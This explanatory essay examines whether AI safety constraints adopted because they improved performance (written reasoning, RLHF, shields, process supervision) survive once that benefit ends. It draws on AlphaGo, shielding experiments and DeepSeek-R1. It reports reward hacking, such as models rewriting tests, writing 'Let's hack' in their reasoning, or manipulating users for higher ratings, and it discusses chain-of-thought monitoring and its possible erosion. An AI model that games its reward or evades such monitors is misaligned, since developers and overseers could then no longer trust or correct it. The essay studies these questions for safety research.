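# What happens to safety constraints that were adopted because they improved performance

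## What does it mean for a safety constraint to pay for itself?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model eight worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, and the share of grade-school math problems it solved rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. They wanted better answers, and although they listed a view into the model's behaviour among the benefits, they called interpretability "just a side effect" in an appendix. Developers went on to train models to reason this way at length, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) such systems have brought significant gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. The side effect also became useful, because anyone who can read the text can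 search it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that exploit a flaw in their training often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

So developers widely adopted a practice because it made AI systems better at their work, and it also makes those systems easier to oversee. Once the performance gain ends, they may keep the practice because people have come to depend on it for safety. They may also let it weaken, drop it, or use it for something else. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of these outcomes. The evidence comes from individual cases in AI and older engineering, and any conclusions depend heavily on what each case can establish.

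A good deal of AI safety may have this history. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) described the company's progress in monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want) as "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples were training on human feedback, which made the early AI assistants work, and monitoring chains of thought, which became possible with reasoning models. These are only two examples from one company, but they are among the best-known methods in the field.

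### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the right token more probable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, to pretrain models of up to 52 billion parameters. A pretrained model imitates text well but is awkward to use, because it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer.

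The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which often follows a round in which the model imitates sample answers. The model produces many answers, each gets a score (the reward), and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score comes from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model is trained to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

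The reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, and a model can earn it in ways they did not want, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever the tests pass might rewrite the tests, or print the expected outputs without computing them.

Learned rewards have a similar weakness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant against one reward model and used the other as an independent check. The two scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used in training rose above the other, which suggests that the assistant was learning the quirks of one reward model. A constraint that limits this can improve both safety and the product,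 since a model that games its reward is usually also a worse product.

### Payoffs and taxes

A limit on how people train, build or use a system is a safety constraint if it lowers the chance of harm, regardless of why they adopted it. Examples include having a model write out its reasoning and making an AI agent wait for a person's approval before it deletes a file.

The payoff of a constraint is the improvement in performance, learning speed, cost or sales that it brings to whoever applies it. Reducing harm to strangers is the purpose of the constraint, but it counts as payoff only to the extent that it improves the developer's own results. The essay *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses a narrower definition. It contrasts "windfalls" with costs, and judges a cost by its effect on a company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. A reputation for safety that takes ten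 years to earn would not count as a payoff on that time scale.

Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method the alignment tax, or safety tax. With P₀ for performance without the constraint and P₁ for performance with it:

tax = P₀ − P₁

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training made a reasoning model less accurate. The model originally gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of harmful questions. Further training on examples of reasoned refusals cut that share to 30.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.40% to 56.31%, a safety tax of about 7 points. Training instead on examples with short, fixed reasoning and a flat refusal cut the harmful share to 0.8%, with a tax of about 31 points.

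The tax is negative when the safer method performs better. If the readable method counts as the safer one, PaLM's written reasoning has a tax of 17.9 − 56.9 = −39 points on those math problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported what it called a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, from rewarding each step of a solution instead of only the final result.

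*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, separates the performance lost by making a model safer from the effort of developing it and the delay before its release. Leike suggests expressing lost performance as extra computation: if the safer model must answer every question twice, with the better answer kept, to match its rival, the tax is 100%. A safety constraint can also add to development work while improving performance. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, took extra work and computation, but Leike notes that human evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the extra computation for the largest version was less than 2% of what pretraining had used.

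Not everyone accepts that a tax can be negative. The reference entry *Alignment Tax* treats "No Tax" as the best case. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the same assumption into its formula, which is in effect max(0, P₀ − P₁). The formula suits the paper's purpose, which is to stop safety training from damaging reasoning, but it can't track how a constraint's benefit changes over time. If the benefit shrank from 39 points to nothing, the formula would give zero throughout.

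A more substantial objection concerns P₀. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from the company AE Studio, argues that RLHF, its main example, made models both less toxic and more capable. A commenter replied that human raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that a model trained on ratings of helpfulness alone would probably be at least as capable, so the harmlessness part still reduces capability. Both can be right, because the essay compares the RLHF model with the raw pretrained model, while the reply compares it with a helpful-only model. Predicting what a developer will do requires a comparison with the best alternative the developer could use at the time, which can change even if the constraint doesn't.

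Whether a constraint helps or hurts performance also depends on the model. Bai and colleagues found that the same RLHF training lowered the test scores of their small models but raised those of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples. On tests with worked examples, the larger models scored about the same as before. Written reasoning can also hurt a small model. PaLM's smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, solved slightly fewer of the math problems with it (4.1%) than without it (4.9%). A constraint that improves one model's performance may therefore not improve another's, and a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

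### Constraints people chose and properties nobody chose

Some constraints were adopted to improve performance, as written reasoning was in the work of Wei and colleagues. A constraint adopted for safety can also improve performance. Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless as well as helpful, and reported that their larger models scored better on tests after this training, which they called an "alignment bonus".

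Whether a safety constraint counts as adopted for performance depends more on who adopted it than on the technique. AE Studio argues in an essay that the leading laboratories took up RLHF largely because they could not compete without it, so one company may have adopted it for safety and another to improve its product. A single company can also have both motives. Pachocki writes that OpenAI understood the potential of monitoring chains of thought at the same time as it developed its reasoning models, so its reasons are harder to separate than those of Wei and colleagues.

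Some safe properties emerge without anyone choosing them. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied one of these, monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. They trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and proper format, not for reasoning that would inform an observer. They scored monitorability from 0 to 1 by multiplying the share of relevant cases that a monitor caught by the share of the remaining cases that it correctly cleared.

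Training on mathematics alone raised the monitorability score by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score then fell by 0.04 from that peak over the next 500. Training on instruction-following raised it by 0.17 early on and a further 0.03 later. Monitorability did not reliably improve as ability did, and in some tests the two moved in opposite directions. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems, but they do show that monitorability can rise or fall depending on the training data.

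The difference matters because a company has to act to drop a constraint, such as by changing the training code or shipping a different design. An unplanned property can fade without anyone noticing, and there may be no decision to find afterwards. Readable reasoning is partly chosen and partly unplanned. Developers chose to have models write out their steps, but Korbak and colleagues argue that the steps are in language people can follow largely because of pretraining on human text. A developer could keep the written steps and lose their readability.

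### What a case has to show

When a safety constraint stops improving performance, it can be kept, weakened, dropped or repurposed. It is kept if it stays in force, and weakened if it stays in force but has less effect. It is dropped if the developer removes or replaces it, and repurposed if the developer retains it for another aim. For example, written reasoning would be weakened if a model still wrote out its steps but did most of its reasoning elsewhere. It would be dropped if a new design no longer wrote them out, and repurposed if a company kept producing the text mainly because customers like to see it.

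A case counts as evidence on this question only if we know that performance was a main reason for adopting the constraint, that the performance benefit later ended, and what the developer did next.

If a constraint was not adopted because it improved performance, its later removal may be a different kind of case. Leike recalls that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which saw wider use. Had OpenAI then loosened the safeguards, it would have been dropping a measure that put it at too great a disadvantage from the start, and we would learn nothing about constraints that once improved performance. Motives are also easy to misreport, since a company has some incentive to describe a lucky choice as a principled one in hindsight. Statements from the time of adoption, such as the "side effect" remark, are better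 evidence than recollections.

While a safety constraint still brings other benefits, its survival shows very little about whether a company would keep it for safety alone. If a company keeps RLHF while its customers prefer the result, we don't learn whether it would still do so if RLHF lost it sales. A benefit can also shrink without disappearing. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), advances in what frontier models can do without written reasoning already cast doubt on the future of monitoring that reasoning. But a model that can do some tasks without written reasoning may still do better with it on others.

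What later happened to a constraint is often the hardest fact to establish. Developers tend to publish a method when it beats the alternative, and they have much less reason to announce that they stopped using it. A paper in which a less constrained method performs better shows that a developer had a motive to switch, but not that anyone did. A developer that publishes nothing further may have kept, weakened or dropped the constraint.

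Even a case with all three facts doesn't establish why the constraint changed. After the constraint stopped improving performance but before it changed, the company may also have faced new competitors, come under new regulators or adopted a different architecture. Leike likewise cautions that the image generators in his own example differed in several ways besides their safeguards, so the link between safeguards and popularity is only a correlation.

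## Why can a constraint help at first and hurt later?

A developer who could always find the best-performing option would never improve performance by limiting harm. The limit only removes options, so the best one left can match the best overall but can't beat it. Yet Bai and colleagues' larger models scored better on tests after training that also taught them to be harmless. Such gains are possible because developers don't find the best option. They train on limited data, with an imperfect method, towards a reward that only approximates what they want. A constraint that improves the result must be making up for one of these limitations, and its benefit should last about as long as the limitation does.

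### The price of a limit

A hypothetical delivery robot earns 10x − x² dollars an hour at speed x, because faster trips bring in more money but breakages grow with the square of the speed. Its best speed is 5, which earns $25. Under a speed limit of 3 it earns $21. Raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 would add about 39 cents, or roughly $4 per unit of speed. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit. It falls to $2 at a limit of 4 and to zero at 5. Raising the limit above 5 makes no difference because the robot would still drive at 5.

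The usual way to solve such problems is to maximise J − λ(C − d), where the multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of harm above the limit. The lecture notes *The method of Lagrange multipliers* give the theorem that, in smooth problems, λ equals the shadow price, which is the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the limit moves. For an upper limit on harm, this rate can't be negative, since loosening the limit only adds options. So for anyone who optimises perfectly, a safety constraint can lower the best achievable value or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

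This argument assumes that the limit doesn't change J. If customers paid more for a robot because they knew it was slow, the limit would change what each speed earns, and the owner could earn more with the limit than without it.

### What a helpful constraint makes up for

An agent that has tried few actions, or a model that has seen few examples, can't yet distinguish good options from bad ones. A rule that excludes some of the bad ones leaves it less to learn. A constraint can also help when the optimiser is weak, because training can settle on a mediocre solution even with plenty of data, and the constraint may steer it towards a better one. If the reward is flawed, a constraint can help by limiting reward hacking.

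More data, longer training and larger models help with scarce experience and weak optimisation, but they don't correct a mistaken reward and can make its effects worse. Suppose the robot's trainer rewards deliveries alone, at 10x, and leaves out breakages. The robot learns to drive as fast as it can. With a top speed of 8, it earns 80 − 64 = $16 after breakages, so a speed limit of 3 raises its earnings by $5, to $21. If a better motor raises the top speed to 10, the robot earns 100 − 100 = $0 without the limit, and the same limit raises its earnings by $21.

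This prediction can be tested on real cases. A constraint that makes up for scarce data or weak optimisation should stop helping as systems grow, and may start to hurt. A constraint that makes up for a flawed reward should keep helping for as long as the flaw remains, and may even help more as systems grow. The penalty for straying from a model's starting point is meant to be a constraint of this second kind. But developers can replace the reward, for example by checking answers against a key instead of asking people to rate them, and the benefit could then end even if systems don't grow. One constraint may do both jobs, so it helps to know what changed just before the benefit ended.

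### A guess that is slightly wrong

A small estimation problem shows how something that helps at first can hurt later. An engineer wants to know the weight at which a robot's gripper fails. Each test gives the true weight plus a random error with a variance of 100, so a single test is typically off by about 10 kg. A handbook also gives a failure weight. The engineer doesn't know that it is 2 kg too low, which is an error on the safe side.

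The average of n tests has an expected squared error of 100/n. If the engineer always reports the midpoint between that average and the handbook figure, the random error is halved and its expected square falls to 25/n. But the midpoint also includes half of the handbook's 2 kg error, which adds 1² = 1. The total expected squared error is therefore 25/n + 1.

| Tests (n) | Tests alone | Midpoint with the handbook | Weight of n/(n + 25) on the tests |
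|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.86 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 1.025 | 0.098 |

With 10 tests, using the handbook cuts the error by almost two thirds. With 75 tests it makes no difference, and with 1,000 the midpoint's error is about ten times that of the tests alone. The handbook figure is the same in each case, but with enough tests the engineer has a better alternative.

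The more accurate the handbook figure is, the longer it helps. If it is off by b, the two methods break even at 300/b² tests, which is 75 tests when b is 2 and 300 when b is 1. If the figure is exactly right, using it never hurts. So constraints don't always become harmful with scale. A constraint that rules out only bad options can keep helping, or at least do no harm.

The last column shows a more flexible way to use the handbook. A Bayesian statistician who expects the figure to be off by about 2 kg gives it a variance of 2² = 4, so it counts as much as 100/4 = 25 tests. The average of the tests then gets a weight of n/(n + 25), and the handbook gets the rest. The expected squared error is 100/(n + 25), which is always below 100/n. The handbook's share falls from 71% at 10 tests to 2.4% at 1,000 without anyone having to decide to stop using it.

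The midpoint keeps a safety margin of 1 kg however many tests there are, and an engineer who cares only about accuracy will eventually want to drop it. The Bayesian estimate is more accurate throughout, but its margin shrinks to about 50 grams by 1,000 tests. This happens without anyone deciding to weaken the margin, because squared error penalizes an error on the safe side as much as an equal error on the unsafe side.

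### Extra rewards that leave the best behaviour alone

Reinforcement learning also uses a kind of guess whose influence fades, called reward shaping. An agent may need hundreds of actions to get any reward, and at first it succeeds only by luck. Designers can speed up learning by adding rewards along the way. This can easily go wrong. If a robot gains a point for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal.

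Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

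[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the run is long enough that γᵀ is close to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the agent started, so shaping shifts the total for every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

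If a robot starts three steps from its goal, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the distance, it collects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 extra points by walking straight there. If it first takes a step back, it collects −1 and then 1 for each of the four steps to the goal, which is also 3. It can't gain extra points by walking back and forth, but it gets feedback after every move. Ng and colleagues report that potentials like this can cut learning time substantially. They also prove that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

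This guarantee has a drawback for safety. Suppose a designer gives low potential to the floor near a staircase. Early in training, the robot learns to stay away from it. But if the fastest route runs past the stairs and the task reward ignores falls, the best policy still takes that route, and a robot that trains for long enough will find it. To protect people in the long run, the designer has to change which policy is best, for example by adding a real penalty for going near the stairs, and that lowers task performance.

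*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, explains more exactly why the help from shaping is temporary. Many agents keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved that an agent whose Q-values start at the potentials makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. Shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing the initial estimates, which experience then overwrites. An agent that stops learning early may still retain traces of those estimates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

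### Human games in AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go programs at first benefited from learning from human games, but that benefit disappeared within about two years. DeepMind used the games to make its programs play well, not as a safety measure, so this history can help explain how a performance benefit ends but can't show whether a developer would give up a safety constraint.

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. A later version with a similar design beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. It was given the rules and started with random moves. In about three days, it played 4.9 million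 games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move to search ahead. Its network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and then beat it 100 games to 0.

That score is weak evidence about the effect of the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. In its own tests, each of two architecture changes added around 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network with the new architecture to imitate human moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. This comparison is still limited because the second network learned only by imitation, which was just the first stage of AlphaGo's training.

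AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and architecture, but with human games and some handcrafted inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11 and had a rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858. The result doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the handcrafted inputs, but by then clearly neither was necessary, and together they may have been holding the program back.

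DeepMind dropped the human games only partly because they had begun to hurt performance. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) called learning without human knowledge a long-standing ambition of AI research and credited the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The self-taught network was a stronger player than the imitator but worse at predicting what human experts would play. This did no harm in Go, but in a system whose decisions people have to anticipate or check, resemblance to human practice could be worth keeping, and a score based on winning would not reflect its loss.

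DeepMind soon extended the approach to chess, where the strongest programs relied on evaluation rules that human experts had refined over decades (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton sees the same pattern across AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he writes that building human knowledge into an AI system "always helps in the short term" but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", while methods that use more computation win. His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, and the statistical speech recognisers that beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He argues that built-in knowledge does harm later because working on it leaves researchers less time for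 methods that use more computation, and because it complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton chose prominent cases and did not count how often built-in knowledge survived, so the essay supports at most a tendency. It also contains an exception, since he writes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. This restricts what the network can learn, but designers kept it as computing power grew, presumably because the assumption behind it is close to true of images. AlphaGo Zero likewise kept the rules of Go. Both constraints are like a handbook figure in the gripper example with an error near zero.

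Most of Sutton's examples involve knowledge that stood in for data or computation. A limit that corrects a mistaken goal serves a different purpose, as in the example of the robot with the faster motor. His argument is therefore no reason to expect developers to stop needing such a limit.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

Shielding is a safety constraint that often speeds up learning. A shield is a program between an agent and its environment that prevents unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build shields from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent within those states.

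In one of their examples, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The agent can still learn anything else, such as which water levels save energy.

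Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. Shielded agents learned faster in small grid worlds, a driving simulation and the water tank. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented violations but didn't affect the score. Some of the speed-up in the grid worlds came about because each blocked action gave the agent an extra training example. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both eventually reached the best policy, so the shielded agents' only advantage there was learning it sooner.

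The benefit of a constraint is easiest to see when success is rare. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that can't see their whole surroundings. In a maze of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield that blocked unsafe moves, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it had successes to learn from. In another task, slipping past a faster robot, the shield seldom restricted the agent's choices and made little difference.

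Recent work has found similar gains, but also that tightening a constraint can reduce them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind, as described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review for *Communications of the ACM*. They tested it with no shield and with shields that allowed a crash risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. With the 3% and 5% shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. With the 0% shield, it had to fly all the way round a building, and its final reward was lower than with the looser shields.

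The shadow-price argument helps explain this result. A drone without a shield could have flown the same routes as the shielded ones, and it too lost reward for crashing. Its lower reward means that training left it with a worse policy than the best one available. A better optimiser or longer training might remove this difference, and then even the looser shields would not improve reward. The long detour under the 0% shield would remain, because the limit itself causes it. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can slow learning, since an agent may need to explore unsafe states to understand its task.

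A constraint can keep improving safety after it stops improving learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put an agent on a slippery path beside lava. With shields, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without shields, it eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. A developer who looked only at the reward late in training might see little reason to keep the shields.

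### What happens when the shield comes off

Training behind a shield can leave an agent dependent on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake, where a shield blocked moves that risked a collision. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield, in a version that rewarded risky play. The agent trained without a shield won 870. The one trained with an ordinary shield won 698, because it had never learned what the shield was protecting it from. A third agent, which had lost points during training whenever the shield blocked one of its moves, won 776.

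With the shield on during the test, the differences between agents nearly disappeared, and every agent won between 906 and 925 games. The agent trained without a shield won 913, up from 870 with the shield off, so the shield still improved play after it had stopped helping with learning. An earlier experiment in the same work used a much simpler learner. With the shield on during testing, the agent trained with it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the agent trained without it. This fits the prediction that a stronger learner gains less from training with a shield, although the map and rewards also differed between the experiments.

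In simulated control problems, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. This gives a company that plans to keep a shield some reason to train with it, but the same training could make removing the shield later more dangerous.

How the shield comes off matters too. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks for 5,000 episodes. In some runs they used the shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it less and less often. An agent could break the safety rule at most once per episode, and these are the average numbers of violations:

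| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal worked far better because the agent met a few hazards, lost reward and learned to avoid them while the shield still caught most of its mistakes. The abstract's claim that such agents "remain safe" is too strong, given the five violations. But the experiment does show that an agent can learn to avoid many of the mistakes a constraint would have blocked, so removing the constraint doesn't always remove all the protection.

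The researchers disagree about what should happen to a shield as the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that corrects the agent's choices must stay active after learning, because nothing guarantees that the trained agent will avoid unsafe actions by itself. Carr and colleagues suggest using even an overly strict shield to get learning started and then phasing it out, in settings where a violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety. Könighofer and colleagues mention an intermediate option, loosening the shield's risk limit as the agent becomes more proficient. All these experiments were simulated, so a crash did no real damage and the experimenter could count every violation before deciding whether to remove the shield.

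## What happened to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning?

Process supervision rewards a model for each step of a solution, but only if a judge accepts that step. In 2023 OpenAI reported that this constraint also produced better answers. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the most influential reasoning models without process supervision.

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. It writes that it will cross out the 6 on the top and bottom, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but crossing out digits isn't a valid step. Outcome supervision compares only the final answer with the answer key, so the model gets full reward and becomes more likely to use the trick again. It may then turn 16/65 into 1/5. Process supervision marks the crossing-out as wrong regardless of the final answer.

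*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes the practical trade-off between outcome and process rewards. An outcome reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute wherever a program can check answers, but it doesn't show which step caused a failure. A process reward adds up the scores given to each step. It gives the model more to learn from, but the scores are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

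People who favoured process supervision for safety also expected it to be useful. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from the research organisation Ought, argued that it would let people apply machine learning to tasks where they can't observe outcomes, such as long-range forecasting or policy decisions. The essay also argued that, in the longer run, process supervision would help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game outcome measures.

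### The early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two types of feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems and measured its final-answer error and its trace error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

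A model rewarded only for correct answers had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions had a rate of 22.3%. Their rates of reasoning errors differed much more, at 19.8% and 11.4%. In one solution, the first model got the right number of face masks after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

In the best-known result, reasoning errors among correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but these figures don't compare the two kinds of supervision. The 14.0% is for PaLM with only worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% is for a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against a reward model that had learned from final answers. A more direct comparison is 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based one. Even these figures are noisy, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model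 and often disagreed. The 12.4% drops to 2.1% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

The reward model's judgments help explain the 3.4% model's low error. Uesato and colleagues trained the reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its judgments matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time and the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might do better by manipulating its users, and in that case rewarding outcomes wouldn't teach it good conduct.

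OpenAI found a clearer performance gain on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly choosing solutions that their current reward model had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They then trained a reward model, based on GPT-4, to predict whether each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step has a probability of 0.98, but 0.08 if one of those steps falls to 0.1.

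For the main test, a separate model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each method picked one solution per problem. Lightman and colleagues report how often the pick was correct:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the table alone can't isolate the effect of step labels. But process supervision still did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions. Lightman and colleagues' explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so marking a whole attempt wrong adds little information, while a step label shows where the mistake is. They think DeepMind saw no such advantage because it had far fewer step labels.

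OpenAI called the performance gain from step labels a "negative alignment tax" and hoped it "could increase the adoption of process supervision", because companies are under pressure to deploy their most capable models. The same pressure would push them towards outcome supervision if it ever produced the more capable model.

The experiment also did not test the most important use of reward models, which is training the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on that model and used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They showed that step labels make a reward model better at choosing, but not that training with such a reward model improves the reasoning of the model being trained.

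### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

*DeepSeek-R1*, first released in January 2025, describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. On mathematics, code and logic problems, the model earned reward for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, whether or not that reasoning was sound.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared them with one another:

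advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every step of a correct answer more likely, including any bad ones. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

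DeepSeek's researchers had studied process rewards in 2024, in the paper that introduced this algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* lists step-level reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels could be poor and human labelling didn't scale. They also wrote that using a learned model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process. They still found these models good at ranking finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested, but decided that the advantages didn't justify the added computation in large-scale training. They gave no figures for the attempt, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

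DeepSeek also rejected learned judges of final answers for these tasks, again because of reward hacking, so it objected to learned judges as much as to rewarding steps. Rewards based on an answer key or a set of program tests were cheaper and harder to fool. The best available alternative to human step labels had improved, though the labels were no less accurate than before.

DeepSeek also had a more ambitious reason, which recalls AlphaGo Zero. It suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. But it did constrain the language of the reasoning in R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It kept this reward despite a slight loss of performance, because people preferred the result. The reward made the reasoning easier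 to read but didn't check whether it was correct.

### Do step labels have a lasting advantage?

Section by section, a long solution offers many places to go wrong, so one might expect learning from results alone to need vastly more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain assumptions it doesn't. Their learner has a log of n past attempts, each with H steps and only a total reward. It looks for a reward for each step such that the sums best match the recorded totals, and then uses those estimates in place of step labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in judging a new policy is at most on the order of

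H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here M is the number of reward functions it considers. C measures how well the log covers the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the logged policy took the same action in that state.

A task might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, where earlier choices don't affect later states. If the logged policy chose between the actions with equal probability and the new policy always takes the first, C is only 2. But the new policy follows its complete path 2²⁰ times as often as the logged one, or about a million times. A simpler analysis of outcome supervision depends on this larger ratio, while Jia and colleagues showed that C is enough. They conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

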